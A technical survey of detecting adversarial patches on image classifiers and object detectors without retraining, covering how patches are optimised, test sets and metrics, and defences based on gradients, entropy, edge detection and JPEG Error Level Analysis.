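# Detecting adversarial patches from signal features of the image, without retraining

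## Adversarial patches and what detection without retraining means

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose content an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model err. The model under attack, called the victim model, is either a classifier, which gives the whole image one label, or an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels each box. The patch may be a block of pixels pasted into an image file, or a printed sticker on a table, a road sign or a shirt. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

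Defenders have tried two broad ways of finding such patches. One is to train a patch detector on examples. The other is to compute signal features, which are fixed formulas applied to the pixels (how varied a region is, how coarse its texture is, how it reacts to compression), and flag the places where the results look odd. Signal features are attractive because, in principle, they work without collecting patches or retraining anything.

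Older attacks on vision models changed every pixel of an image, but by too little for a person to notice. The attacker keeps each pixel within a small limit ε of its original value and searches for the image that most raises the score of a wrong class. A patch attack instead changes only one region of the image, where the pixels can take any value. In *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), by Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. A patch that size has a position and an edge, and perhaps statistics of its own, so it gives a detector much more to find than the older attacks did.

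### How attackers make a patch

One formula describes how a patch enters an image:

X_adv = M · A(P) + (1 − M) · X

X is the clean image, P is the patch, and A is a transformation that rotates, scales and moves the patch into place. M is a mask the size of the image, with ones where the patch goes and zeros everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the result has the transformed patch's pixels where M is 1 and the clean image's pixels where M is 0.

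To find P, the attacker usually starts from random pixels and repeats a short loop. Take a training image, draw a random position and a random transformation, paste the patch in by the formula, and run the victim model. Then compute a loss, a number that is low when the model makes the desired mistake. Every step in this chain is differentiable, so the attacker can work out how each pixel of the patch affects the loss and shift it slightly in the direction that lowers it. The weights of the victim model stay frozen; only the patch changes. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, the attacker looks for the P that maximises

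E[ log Pr(target class | X_adv) ]

where the average E runs over images, positions and transformations. Researchers call this averaging Expectation over Transformation. It is the reason why a single patch can work in scenes its maker has never seen.

The loop needs little data. Pintor and colleagues optimised each patch on 20 images for 5,000 passes, rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it by up to 68 pixels. They optimised it against three networks at once so that it would also work on others. For patches that must still work when photographed, attackers use a wider range of transformations. *Vision Transformers* (2025) lists rotations of up to 20 degrees, sizes from 25% to 125% of the original, shear, changes of brightness and contrast, and added noise.

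Printing brings constraints of its own. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that hides the person who holds it from the object detector YOLOv2. They added two penalties to the loss. The non-printability score sums, over all pixels of the patch, the distance to the nearest colour that a printer can produce. The total variation,

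L_tv = Σ √( (p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)² ),

is small when neighbouring pixels resemble each other. So an attacker who only wants a patch that prints well is already smoothing it, and roughness is one of the things that signal features look for.

On the test photographs of the INRIA Person set, the best of these patches cut the share of people that YOLOv2 found from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% by definition, because the detector's own output on the clean images served as the reference. A patch of random noise cut the share only to 87.14%, so about 13 points of the loss come from covering part of a person and the other 61 from the optimisation.

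A patch also need not look like noise. Brown and colleagues kept one close to a tie-dye pattern during optimisation, and it retained much of its effectiveness. Later attackers have used image generators to make natural-looking patches, which resemble ordinary pictures such as a dog or a cartoon. *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) instead uses real stickers, with designs like those sold in shops, and leaves their pixels unchanged. It searches for the position and angle on a face that make a face recognition model fail. The algorithm tries a set of placements, uses the model's scores to select the best ones, and varies those, all without access to the model's weights.

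### Where the patch enters, and what the attacker wants

An attacker adds a digital patch to the image file after capture, which requires access to that file or to the system's input. A physical patch needs no such access, because the attacker places a print or a display in the scene and the victim's own camera captures it. For this reason, *SpaNN* (2025) describes patch attacks as more feasible than digital ones.

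Printing and photographing a patch also weakens the attack. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) made 60 patches, which caused a false detection by the object detector Faster R-CNN in 77% of cases when pasted into photographs and 38% when printed and photographed. For another detector, SSD, the rate fell from 65% to 17%. Part of that drop is due to patch size, because the pasted patches covered 5 to 25% of the image and the photographed ones generally covered about 2%.

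A hiding attack makes an object detector miss a real object, as with the cardboard square of Thys and colleagues. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that does not exist. Braunegg and colleagues give the example of a patch on the road that a self-driving car's detector labels as a car, causing the vehicle to brake or swerve unnecessarily. An altering attack makes the detector assign the wrong class to an object it still detects. In classification, the main division is between untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. In face recognition, these are called dodging and impersonation, respectively.

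A signal feature depends only on pixels, so the aim of the attack should have little effect on it. The aim matters more for defences that inspect the victim model's output. For example, one method that Braunegg and colleagues tested checks how stable each detection is when parts of the network drop out at random. It can expose a false object, but a patch that successfully hides an object leaves no detection to check.

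### The detection pipeline

Most patch detectors, whether their scoring formula was written by people or learned by a network, follow the same steps. They first compute a score map, an image-sized grid with a suspicion score at each location. A threshold or a segmentation algorithm then turns the map into a mask of suspected regions. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues) expresses this step as keeping every candidate region m for which f(x, m) > τ, where f is the scoring function and τ the threshold. The system can then raise an alarm, or remove the region and rerun the victim model on the repaired image. The detector in *Signals Are All You Need* (Bunzel, Frick and colleagues, 2024), a Fraunhofer project, follows these steps with recompression error or texture statistics as its score.

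Raising an alarm takes only one correct decision per image, while removing a patch requires identifying the right pixels. If the threshold τ is too low, the mask also covers foliage and other busy natural textures, and the victim model loses parts of the scene that it needs. If τ is too high, part of the patch remains and may still work.

Inpainting replaces a detected patch with plausible content, either by extending the surrounding pixels or with a generative network. Bunzel and Gelbing tested a cruder option, covering the patch with a plain block. They found that this takes less computation and avoids many of the hallucinated objects and false detections that inpainting with diffusion models (a class of image generators) tends to cause.

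### Three meanings of "without retraining"

The phrase turns up in a good many papers on patch defence, and it does not always promise the same thing.

In its weakest sense, detection without retraining means that the victim model stays unchanged. This rules out adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model itself on attacked images, but little else. For example, Braunegg and colleagues trained a separate Faster R-CNN to find patches, using photographs into which they had pasted synthetic ones. This meets the definition because filtering images with a separate detector does not change the victim model.

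On a stricter reading, "without retraining" means that the patch finder is never trained on patches. The same team also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses small windows of an image and rebuilds them. They trained it only on clean photographs and treated the windows it rebuilt badly as suspicious. *Patching the Cracks* (Bunzel, 2024) describes a search for high-entropy regions, where pixel values are widely spread, as working "without prior training", which implies at least that the search was not trained on patches.

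In the strictest sense, "without retraining" would exclude every fitted component, including statistics from clean images, thresholds tuned on them, and pretrained networks. Few complete systems meet this standard. Wang and colleagues call their method, APEX, "zero-shot" and stress that it needs no retraining, which is a fair description as far as patches are concerned. But APEX starts from an object detector's low-confidence boxes, takes outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), and repaints with the inpainting network LaMa, and other people had already trained all three models.

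| Defence | Victim model unchanged | No training on patches | Nothing fitted or pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the victim model | no | no | no |
| Patch finder trained on pasted patches (Braunegg and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| Autoencoder trained on clean photographs (Braunegg and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| APEX (Wang and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed formula with a threshold | yes | yes | only if nobody tuned the threshold on images |

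Even the formulas in the last row involve some fitting. Researchers have to choose the threshold and the formula, and they measure entropy because the patches they had seen were high in entropy. Choices made this way can fail just as fitting by gradient descent can when a new kind of patch appears. A signal-based detector also no longer meets the strictest sense of "without retraining" if its last step repairs the image with a diffusion model, which is itself trained.

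Which sense matters depends on the user. An operator who bought a closed model and cannot alter it needs only the first. Someone worried about attacks that do not exist yet will care about the second. The third matters mostly when there is no room for another neural network or no representative data for calibration.

### The test sets

APRICOT is the main public collection of physical patches. It has 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, which 20 volunteers took with their phones in the summer of 2019, indoors and outdoors and from varied distances and angles. Each patch was designed to make one of three object detectors report one of ten objects, such as an apple or a suitcase. Every photograph contains exactly one patch, so a test of false alarms needs clean images from elsewhere, and Braunegg and colleagues suggest COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.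 Because the patched and clean images then come from different sources, a feature that responds to resolution or compression could partly separate the two collections without detecting the patches.

ImageNet-Patch covers digital patches against classifiers. Pintor and colleagues applied 10 patches, each with a different target class (such as "banana" or "cellular phone"), to the same 5,000 images, producing 50,000 attacked images. The scale is useful, but all the patches are squares of the same size made with the same optimisation method.

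INRIA Person is a set of pedestrian photographs that predates patch attacks, so it contains no patches and experimenters paste their own onto the people. dbcollection's *INRIA Pedestrian* lists 614 entries for training and 288 for testing. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) pasted 94 patches onto the people for their benchmark of eleven defences, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, and also used COCO photographs.

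For faces, researchers combine portraits from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) with the stickers of Wei and colleagues, who kept them off the eyes and mouth so that the result looks natural. These stickers are an awkward test case because only their placement makes them adversarial. A detector that flags one has detected the sticker itself, and would presumably flag the same sticker in a harmless spot.

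### The measures

Image-level accuracy is the share of all images, patched and clean, that the detector classifies correctly. If it flags 90 of 100 patched images and wrongly flags 20 of 100 clean ones, its accuracy is (90 + 80) / 200 = 85%. Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of patched images. In the full pairing of APRICOT with COCO, only about 2.5% of the images contain a patch, so a detector that never flagged an image would score about 97.5%.

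Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted region matches the true one. It is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is shifted sideways by 50, the overlap is 5,000 pixels, the total area is 15,000, and the IoU is 0.33. The IoU needed to count as a hit is a convention. The code on the page *INRIA Pedestrian Detector* requires more than 0.5. Braunegg and colleagues accepted 0.10 when they counted false detections, because a patch often triggers a cluster of small boxes.

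Average precision (AP) summarises an object detector's performance over all confidence levels. It is the area under the curve of precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) against recall (the share of true objects found). Suppose an image shows two people and the detector returns three boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, the boxes are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when recall reaches one half and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. Papers often report AP multiplied by 100. In *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (2022), a patch lowers the person AP of YOLOv2 on INRIA from 89.63 to 18.80. AP can also measure how well a patch finder locates patches, but a high patch AP does not guarantee that the attacked detector recovers its person AP.

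Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attacker achieves their aim. The aim has to be stated along with the rate. If a patch is meant to make a classifier label a dog as a banana and the classifier answers "cat", the targeted attack has failed even though the label is wrong. Pintor and colleagues saw this on a large scale with adversarially trained classifiers. The patches almost never produced their target class, but they reduced accuracy about as much as they did for ordinary models.

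## The view that patches show up as unusually busy regions

Many signal-based defences assume that a patch has more edges, finer detail and a wider spread of pixel values than an ordinary piece of a photograph of the same size. If so, a defender can find patches by scanning an image for unusually busy regions. A defender can measure busyness with gradients, which show how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next, or with entropy, which shows how spread out the pixel values are. The two measures often agree, but they differ for printed text and smooth patches, and this causes some of the disagreements between defences.

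### Why optimisation should make a patch busy

Natural images are fairly predictable. If someone covers part of a wall or a face, the surrounding pixels give a good idea of what lies underneath. The optimisation that produces a patch does not push neighbouring pixels to be similar unless the attacker adds a penalty on their differences, such as total variation.

The patch also has to override the rest of the image from a small area, perhaps 5% of the total, in scenes the attacker has never seen. In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) argue that the attacker therefore has to concentrate a lot of information in that area, which makes it hard to predict and high in entropy.

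They checked this by comparing 50-by-50-pixel crops from ordinary photographs with crops of the same size from a collection of patches, some their own and some from other attack papers. The mean entropy of the patch crops was at least about 30% higher, though the two groups overlapped slightly. They also tracked entropy while making a patch with the method of Brown and colleagues, starting from a uniform image, which has zero entropy. The patch's entropy soon passed the average for natural crops of the same size and came close to that of random noise.

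This run is more informative than the comparison of crops because it started from a uniform patch. Attackers usually start from random pixels, so a finished patch might be noisy only because the optimisation never removed the initial noise. In this run, the optimisation itself added the noise.

Smoothing a patch seems to help the attacker less than expected. Thys and colleagues penalised roughness when making their patch against YOLOv2, but Tarchoun and colleagues' entropy-based detector still located 93.49% of such patches in indoor photographs.

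The view that patches are busy is reasonable, because there is a mechanism and the measurements go in the direction it predicts. But this doesn't prove that a patch has to be busy. Tarchoun and colleagues present the link as an empirical finding that still needs a theoretical proof, and the patches they measured came from attack methods known by 2023.

### Local Gradients Smoothing

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) introduces a defence, LGS, that uses only image gradients and has no trained parts. It weakens the busiest blocks of every image before the image reaches the classifier, without determining whether a patch is present.

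LGS begins with the gradient magnitude at each pixel, where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions:

‖∇x‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

A pixel that differs by 30 from its horizontal neighbour and by 40 from its vertical one has a gradient magnitude of 50. LGS then rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1:

g(x) = (‖∇x‖ − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum come from the whole image, so g is a relative measure in which the steepest edge always gets a 1 and the flattest spot a 0. Suppose gradients in the image range from 0 to 200, and the pixels in some block have an average gradient of 30. The block's average g is then 0.15. If the scene also contained an edge of 350, the unchanged block would average only 0.086.

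Suppressing every steep pixel damages the outlines of real objects and lowers accuracy on clean images, so Naseer and colleagues added a windowed search to LGS. It divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and averages g within each one. It keeps the values in blocks that average more than 0.1 and sets g to zero in all others.

The averaging helps to separate a patch from an outline. A sharp line one pixel wide crosses 15 of the 225 pixels in a block, so even if g equals 1 along the whole line, the block averages only 0.067 and escapes. A block full of detail passes the threshold easily. (So would a block with two such lines, which is a hint of the trouble that foliage and lettering can cause.)

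Finally, LGS puts the blocks back together and multiplies each pixel by one minus its scaled gradient:

T(x) = x · (1 − λ g(x))

The factor λ sets how strongly LGS darkens a pixel, and LGS limits λg(x) to the range from 0 to 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel of brightness 200 with g = 0.2 drops to 200 × (1 − 0.46) = 108, and a pixel with g of 0.44 or more goes to zero. Despite its name, LGS darkens detailed pixels rather than blurring them.

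The original tests used the Inception v3 classifier and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attack was LaVAN, a method from the same year that optimises a small square of noise for one image and position. Naseer and colleagues placed the squares near the border, where they were least likely to cover the main object. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier labelled correctly.

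| Defence | No attack | Patch of 2% | Patch of 3% | Patch of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05 | 70.90 | 69.84 | 69.37 |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72 | 67.68 | 64.13 | 55.67 |
| Digital watermarking | 52.77 | 67.70 | 66.19 | 64.57 |
| Median filter | 70.59 | 63.90 | 62.15 | 59.81 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.04 | 45.00 | 33.72 | 22.04 |

LGS brought accuracy under attack almost back to its level on clean images, which was a striking result for 2018. But LaVAN is a fragile attack, and Naseer and colleagues note that it loses its effect if the noise moves even slightly. This may be why a plain median filter, which does not look for patches, also recovers most of the accuracy.

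Their other experiment is more convincing because it uses a patch that works across positions and scenes, so a small disturbance is not enough to break it. They prepared 1,000 images with patches of the kind that Brown and colleagues introduced, each covering about 10% of the image, and Inception v3 labelled all of them "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. The classifier labelled 90.5% of the images correctly with LGS, 49.1% with the median filter and 45% with JPEG compression. The gap between LGS and a general-purpose filter is much wider here.

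The digital watermarking defence finds the patch with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that influence the classifier most. In a clean image those pixels usually belong to the real object, so the defence damages what the classifier needs, and accuracy without any attack falls to 52.77%. A measure that depends only on pixels avoids this particular mistake but can still reduce accuracy on clean images. LGS with λ = 2.3 lowers it by 4.56 points, a net loss of about one image in 22. Lowering λ to 1.5 reduces the loss to 2.89 points, but accuracy against the largest patches falls from 69.37% to 55.67%.

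### Entropy

Entropy depends only on how often each pixel value occurs in a window. If p is the share of the window's pixels that have a given grey level, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all grey levels and the result is in bits. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0. Two equally frequent grey levels give 1 bit, and 16 equally frequent levels give 4 bits. An ordinary image has 256 possible levels, so the maximum is 8 bits. Small windows cannot reach it, because a window of 15 by 15 holds only 225 pixels and tops out at about 7.8 bits.

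The entropy formula ignores where the pixels are, so entropy and gradients can disagree completely. A fine checkerboard of black and white pixels has some of the steepest gradients possible but an entropy of only 1 bit. A smooth ramp through all 256 grey levels has an entropy of 8 bits but almost no gradient anywhere. An attacker who smooths a patch will lower its gradients but may barely change its entropy.

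### Jedi

Jedi, the defence of Tarchoun and colleagues, slides a window over the image and computes H at every position. The result is a score map of local entropy. Jedi keeps only the positions that exceed

thr = μ_clean + (w_tolerance + w_image) · σ_clean

Here μ_clean and σ_clean are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in clean images from the same dataset or application. The weight w_tolerance reflects the risk of a false alarm the operator accepts, and w_image adapts the threshold to the distribution of entropy in the image being checked. If clean windows averaged 5 bits with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the two weights added up to 1.5, the threshold would be 6.2 bits.

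Thresholding usually leaves a set of fragments, which may miss parts of the patch and include busy parts of the scene. Jedi first deletes scattered clusters, on the reasoning that high entropy in natural images mostly follows edges and is therefore scattered. A small autoencoder, with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, then takes the thresholded entropy map and completes the remaining fragments into a full mask of the patch's presumed outline.

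In the last step, inpainting, Jedi fills the masked region from its border inwards with weighted sums of nearby pixels outside the mask. The repair only has to stop the patch from working and does not have to restore the original scene.

Jedi is only partly a fixed formula. Its entropy calculation and inpainting have no trained weights, but its threshold depends on statistics from clean images, and Tarchoun and colleagues chose the window size and padding by searching for the best performance. They trained the autoencoder on patch masks, which they made by simulating attacks on images set aside for that purpose and by drawing the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches.

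Jedi leaves the victim model unchanged, but its autoencoder is trained on patches. The autoencoder has learned the outline of a patch, not its texture, so a patch with a new kind of pattern should be no harder for it than a familiar one, as long as the patch has high entropy. A long, thin patch, or one split into several pieces, might well be harder.

Using Jedi to raise an alarm takes one more step, which *SpaNN* describes in pseudocode. The system runs the victim model on both the original image and the repaired one, and reports an attack if the predictions differ. This makes some false masks harmless, because painting over a hedge triggers an alarm only if the prediction changes. It also means that a patch that fails to fool the model passes without an alarm, which most operators would presumably accept.

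Tarchoun and colleagues tested Jedi on two classification datasets, ImageNet and Pascal VOC 07, and on two sets of images with people, CASIA (indoors, under controlled conditions) and INRIA (outdoors). The first two rows of the table give accuracy and the last two give AP, all in per cent. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Data | Clean | With patch | After Jedi | Share of the loss recovered |
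|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.10 | 39.26 | 64.34 | 72 |
| Pascal VOC 07 | 72.17 | 26.94 | 66.40 | 87 |
| CASIA | 91.47 | 39.60 | 88.21 | 94 |
| INRIA | 53.22 | 12.17 | 28.03 | 39 |

Jedi's mask matched the true patch with an IoU above 0.5 for 87.20% of patches on ImageNet, 90.71% on Pascal and 93.49% on CASIA. The corresponding figures for LGS were 44.50%, 34.30% and 57.25%, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because LGS was never meant to draw a tight outline.

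The order reversed on INRIA with natural-looking patches, where Jedi located 38.80% and LGS 73.11%. Tarchoun and colleagues conclude that Jedi accurately locates 85.3% to 93.5% of patches, a range that excludes this result. The result is awkward for them because they present resistance to natural-looking patches as a main advantage of entropy over gradients. But they also report that Jedi reversed up to 76% of successful attacks with such patches, so it can apparently repair many images without an accurate outline of the patch.

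All of these figures come from the people who designed the defences. Outside comparisons, including the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, are covered later with the common tests. Attacks designed to get past LGS and Jedi are covered in the discussion of whether an attacker can remove the signal.

### Edge detection on photographed patches

The tests of LGS and Jedi described so far used digital patches. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) applied the same idea to printed patches in *Adversarial Patch Detection and Mitigation by Detecting High Entropy Regions*. Despite the paper's title, their method uses edge detection, which marks where brightness changes abruptly. They reason that patches are high-entropy regions full of edges and details, so a patch should appear as a dense cluster in the edge map.

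The evaluation used subsets of APRICOT and COCO. On the images that contained a patch, the method achieved an IoU of over 88%, which is a close fit. For a square patch 100 pixels wide, a predicted square that extends just 3 pixels too far on every side lowers the IoU to 89%.

The result supports the assumption that patches are unusually busy. The patches in APRICOT had been printed and photographed with a phone, and enough of their edges evidently survived to outline them, even in ordinary indoor and outdoor scenes with competing detail. But the IoU was measured only on images that contain a patch, so it doesn't show whether the method would also outline a bookshelf in a clean COCO photograph. For an alarm system, the number of false alarms on clean images matters at least as much as the accuracy of the outlines.

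### Foliage, text and crowds

The main objection to this approach is that many harmless things are also busy. A tree in leaf and a crowd seen from a distance both have thousands of small edges and a wide range of brightness, and a page of print is dense with sharp transitions. A detector that responds to busyness will respond to these as well.

An average difference between patches and photographs does not show that a detector will work, because the detector examines many windows per image. An image of 500 by 500 pixels contains 100 separate windows of 50 by 50. If entropy in clean windows follows a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3% of clean windows exceed it, or more than two per image. If the windows were independent, 90% of clean images would contain at least one false hit. Real windows are far from independent, because neighboring windows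 often contain similar texture, such as leaves. Fewer clean images would therefore have a false hit, but those that did would tend to have several side by side.

This kind of clustering is a problem for Jedi's clean-up step, which deletes scattered fragments. That works on the outlines of furniture and buildings, but a hedge produces one large connected region of high entropy, much as a patch does, and the autoencoder may complete it into a mask.

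Busy scenes can affect the two measures differently. Black print on white paper has very steep edges but few grey levels. If a tenth of the pixels are black and the rest white, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. The grey rims of the letters in a real photograph raise it, but print should still be harder for a gradient-based detector than for an entropy-based one. Foliage is difficult for both. A sunset or a softly lit wall, with many grey levels and hardly any edges, can have high entropy but produce almost no response from LGS.

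Tarchoun and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried fixed thresholds between about 5 and 6.1 bits. They concluded that no fixed value was suitable because outdoor scenes vary too much. Their formula helps by using a mean and standard deviation from clean images, but those images have to resemble the ones the system will encounter. If an operator calibrates on a corridor and then moves the camera to a park, the mean and standard deviation will be wrong. Adjusting w_image can compensate for some of the difference, but raising the threshold for a leafy scene also makes it easier for a patch to stay below it.

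Jedi's own results fit this picture, though not perfectly. It recovered 94% of the lost AP on the indoor images of CASIA but only 39% on the outdoor images of INRIA. Busy backgrounds are an obvious explanation, but they may not be the whole one, because Jedi also recovered 87% of the lost accuracy on Pascal, which Tarchoun and colleagues chose because its scenes range from clear skies to cities and forests. The difference may lie partly in the task. A classifier gives one label to the whole image and can often still get it right when part of the background is masked, whereas a person detector can miss a distant pedestrian if the mask is slightly too large or in the wrong place.

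The harm from a false hit depends on what the system does with it. LGS only darkens the detail, which lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points in the tests on ImageNet. Inpainting removes the whole region, so even where the people in the scene remain detectable, the system may have erased a sign, a licence plate or a shop front that someone needed later.

### Adding evidence from the victim model

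One solution is to check for another signal besides busyness. In *We Can Always Catch You*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) use two signatures of patches that hide people from detectors such as YOLO. The patch region has high entropy and a high score from Guided Grad-CAM, a technique that traces a network's output back through its layers to find the pixels that contributed most to it.

Combining entropy with influence on the network makes sense because the two measures tend to fail on different things. A hedge has high entropy but normally has little influence on whether the network reports a person, while a real pedestrian has a lot of influence but usually less entropy than a patch. A patch must influence the network to work, and if the argument for busyness is right, it also has high entropy. The digital watermarking defence in the LGS comparison shows what can go wrong when a defender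 relies on influence alone.

The original version, *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), used only the Grad-CAM evidence as its signature. Its abstract describes the method as fast and effective, so it is unclear how much the later entropy signature adds.

Guided Grad-CAM requires access to the inside of the victim model, because the defender has to send gradients back through it, though without retraining or altering it. An operator who bought a closed system cannot do this. LGS and Jedi's entropy map need only the image.

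Li and colleagues also propose a method that uses no signature. It relies on a detector's tendency to find a hidden person in part of the image but miss them in the whole. The method runs the detector on a small region, then on progressively larger ones. If the detector finds a person in a smaller region but not in the full image, something in the rest of the image has probably suppressed the detection.

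This check does not depend on whether the patch is noisy or smooth, and foliage has no obvious way of triggering it. However, it loses the main advantages of a signal feature, because the detector has to run several times per image and the evidence comes from the victim model's behaviour. It also suits hiding attacks best. A patch that makes the detector report a car on an empty road would need a different test, because the false car can appear both in the small region and in the full image.

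## Error Level Analysis and texture statistics as patch detectors

Gradients and entropy measure how busy a region looks. Error Level Analysis (ELA) measures how a region changes when the image is saved again as a JPEG, which can expose content pasted into a finished photograph. Texture statistics describe how grey levels are arranged, which entropy does not measure. *Signals Are All You Need*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, presents a patch detector based on each measure. On digital patches, the ELA detector reached accuracies between 86% and 93%, and the texture detector reached 86% and 67%. On photographs of printed patches, they reached 80% and 81%, respectively.

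### How JPEG rounds an image

ELA depends on one step of JPEG compression, the rounding. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each. The DCT rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern, from even brightness across the whole block to the finest alternation of dark and light. Levecque, Butora and Bas (2024), in *Dual JPEG Compatibility*, write the compression of a pixel block x as

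c = [ DCT(x) / Q ]

where the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number and Q is a table of 64 step sizes, one per coefficient. To open the file, a program multiplies by the steps again and reverses the transform:

y = [ IDCT(Q · c) ]

It also limits the result to between 0 and 255. The quality setting determines Q. At quality 100 every step is 1, and at lower qualities the steps are larger and the file loses more detail.

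Saving the image moves every coefficient to a multiple of its step, so a second save with the same steps leaves the coefficients unchanged. For example, if a coefficient is 37 and its step is 10, the first save divides to get 3.7, rounds to 4, and multiplies to get 40, an error of 3. The second save divides 40 by 10 to get exactly 4, so the coefficient comes back as 40 with no further error.

In practice, the program rounds the pixels to whole numbers when it opens the file, which changes the coefficients slightly before the second save. Levecque and colleagues calculate a limit on this change. Rounding moves each of the 64 pixels by at most half a grey level, so the length of the whole error (the square root of the summed squares) is at most √(64 × ¼) = 4. The DCT preserves this length, so no coefficient can move by more than 4. With a step of 10, a coefficient would have to move by at least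 5 to round to a different multiple, so the 40 still returns to 40. This assumes a greyscale image in which no pixel was clipped at 0 or 255. With steps below 8, this guarantee no longer holds, and a high-quality file can keep changing slightly from one save to the next.

### What ELA measures

ELA comes from image forensics. Neal Krawetz presented it to the security conference Black Hat in 2007, in *A Picture's Worth*, as a way of finding manipulated parts of photographs. The computation is short. The defender saves the image at a known quality q and takes the difference:

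ELA(x) = | x − JPEG_q(x) |

The image is usually resaved at a high JPEG quality. IPLab's *Error Level Analysis*, a guide to a plugin for the image program ImageJ, gives 95 as an example, and *Scientific Image Tampering Detection Based On Noise Inconsistencies* (Xiang and Acuna, 2020) gives 90.

Suppose an attacker pastes a freshly optimised patch into a photograph saved with a JPEG quantisation step of 10, then passes on the result without compressing it again. The defender resaves it with the same step. A background coefficient of 40 stays at 40, while a patch coefficient of 37 rounds to 40. Because the patch's coefficients have no relation to multiples of 10, their errors spread evenly between 0 and 5 and average 2.5. The background's errors are near zero, so the patch shows up as a bright area on a dark error map, whatever it depicts.

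This works even for many patches that were once JPEGs themselves. A patch's coefficients still fall on multiples of the step only if its old 8 by 8 blocks line up with those of the photograph, and Levecque and colleagues put the chance of that at 1 in 64 for a random position. Otherwise each new block mixes parts of several old ones.

The defender usually has to guess the background's original quality, and a wrong guess weakens the contrast between patch and background. With a step of 6 instead of 10, the background coefficient of 40 moves to 42 and the patch coefficient of 37 moves to 36, so here the background has the larger error. The patch will often stand out anyway, because heavy compression sets most of a photograph's fine-detail coefficients to zero, which is a multiple of every step, while a noisy patch has few zeros.

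By the rounding argument above, a second save with the same steps changes almost nothing. Xiang and Acuna write instead that resaving a quality-90 image at quality 90 is equivalent to saving it once at quality 81, as if the percentages multiplied, which can't be right in general. Hany Farid's JPEG ghosts, a related forensic method, depends on the second save having little effect. It recompresses the image and looks for regions that barely change at a given quality, because they were probably saved at that quality before. On the rounding account, the best quality for a defender to use is that of the background, though one who believes the multiplication rule might think that any quality will do.

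ELA also responds to texture. FotoForensics' *Tutorial*, an online guide to the method, notes that a blue sky or a white wall will usually have a lower error than high-contrast edges, even in an untouched photograph. It recommends comparing edges with edges and surfaces with similar surfaces. A person can make these comparisons by eye, but a program that only looks for bright areas may wrongly flag high-contrast objects, such as a picket fence.

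An ELA detector can find a patch because the patch has a different compression history from the rest of the image, or because it contains a lot of detail that JPEG reproduces poorly. A camera compresses a printed patch together with the scene, so only the detail can reveal it. The difference in compression history may also be missing from digital test sets. Shrinking a photograph recalculates every pixel, so its DCT coefficients are no longer multiples of the original quantization steps. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, while ImageNet-Patch images measure 224 by 224 pixels. If resizing had already erased the background's compression history when the patch was added, the detector must have been responding mainly to detail.

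Levecque and colleagues test compression history alone. For each block, their program searches for an earlier block that the known JPEG steps would have turned into this one. If it can prove that none exists, someone has changed the block. Every untouched block has such a predecessor, even in foliage or lettering, so the test gives no false alarms when the JPEG software is known perfectly. The user must know which software and settings produced the file, and the search covers so many candidates that it can take minutes per block at quality 100. Levecque and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. ELA is quick and needs little knowledge of the file, but its output depends on both compression history and texture.

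### When patch and photograph are saved together

The compression trace depends on what happens to the file after the attacker pastes the patch. If the attacker saves the whole image with a step of 10, the patch coefficient of 37 becomes 40, the same value as its neighbour in the background. Another save at that step changes neither coefficient because both are already multiples of 10, so the first save has removed the trace.

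A joint save at a different quality may still leave a detectable difference between the patch and the background. For example, if the background was first saved with a quantization step of 10 and the joint save uses a finer step of 4, background values of 20 and 40 stay the same, while values of 10 and 30 move by 2. The patch's values can land on any multiple of 4. If the defender then tests with a step of 10, the average error is 1 in the background and 2.4 in the patch (assuming values spread evenly over the multiples), so the patch is fainter than before but still visible. With a coarser joint step of 20, both regions end up on multiples of 20 and the test can't distinguish them.

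Experiments by Levecque and colleagues on 1,338 colour images, using all quality settings from 50 to 100, fit this arithmetic. Their test can detect a manipulation after recompression when the second save had a higher quality than the first, but it fails when the second quality was much lower. A defender should therefore run ELA on a file as early as possible, before a website or messaging service compresses it again at a lower quality.

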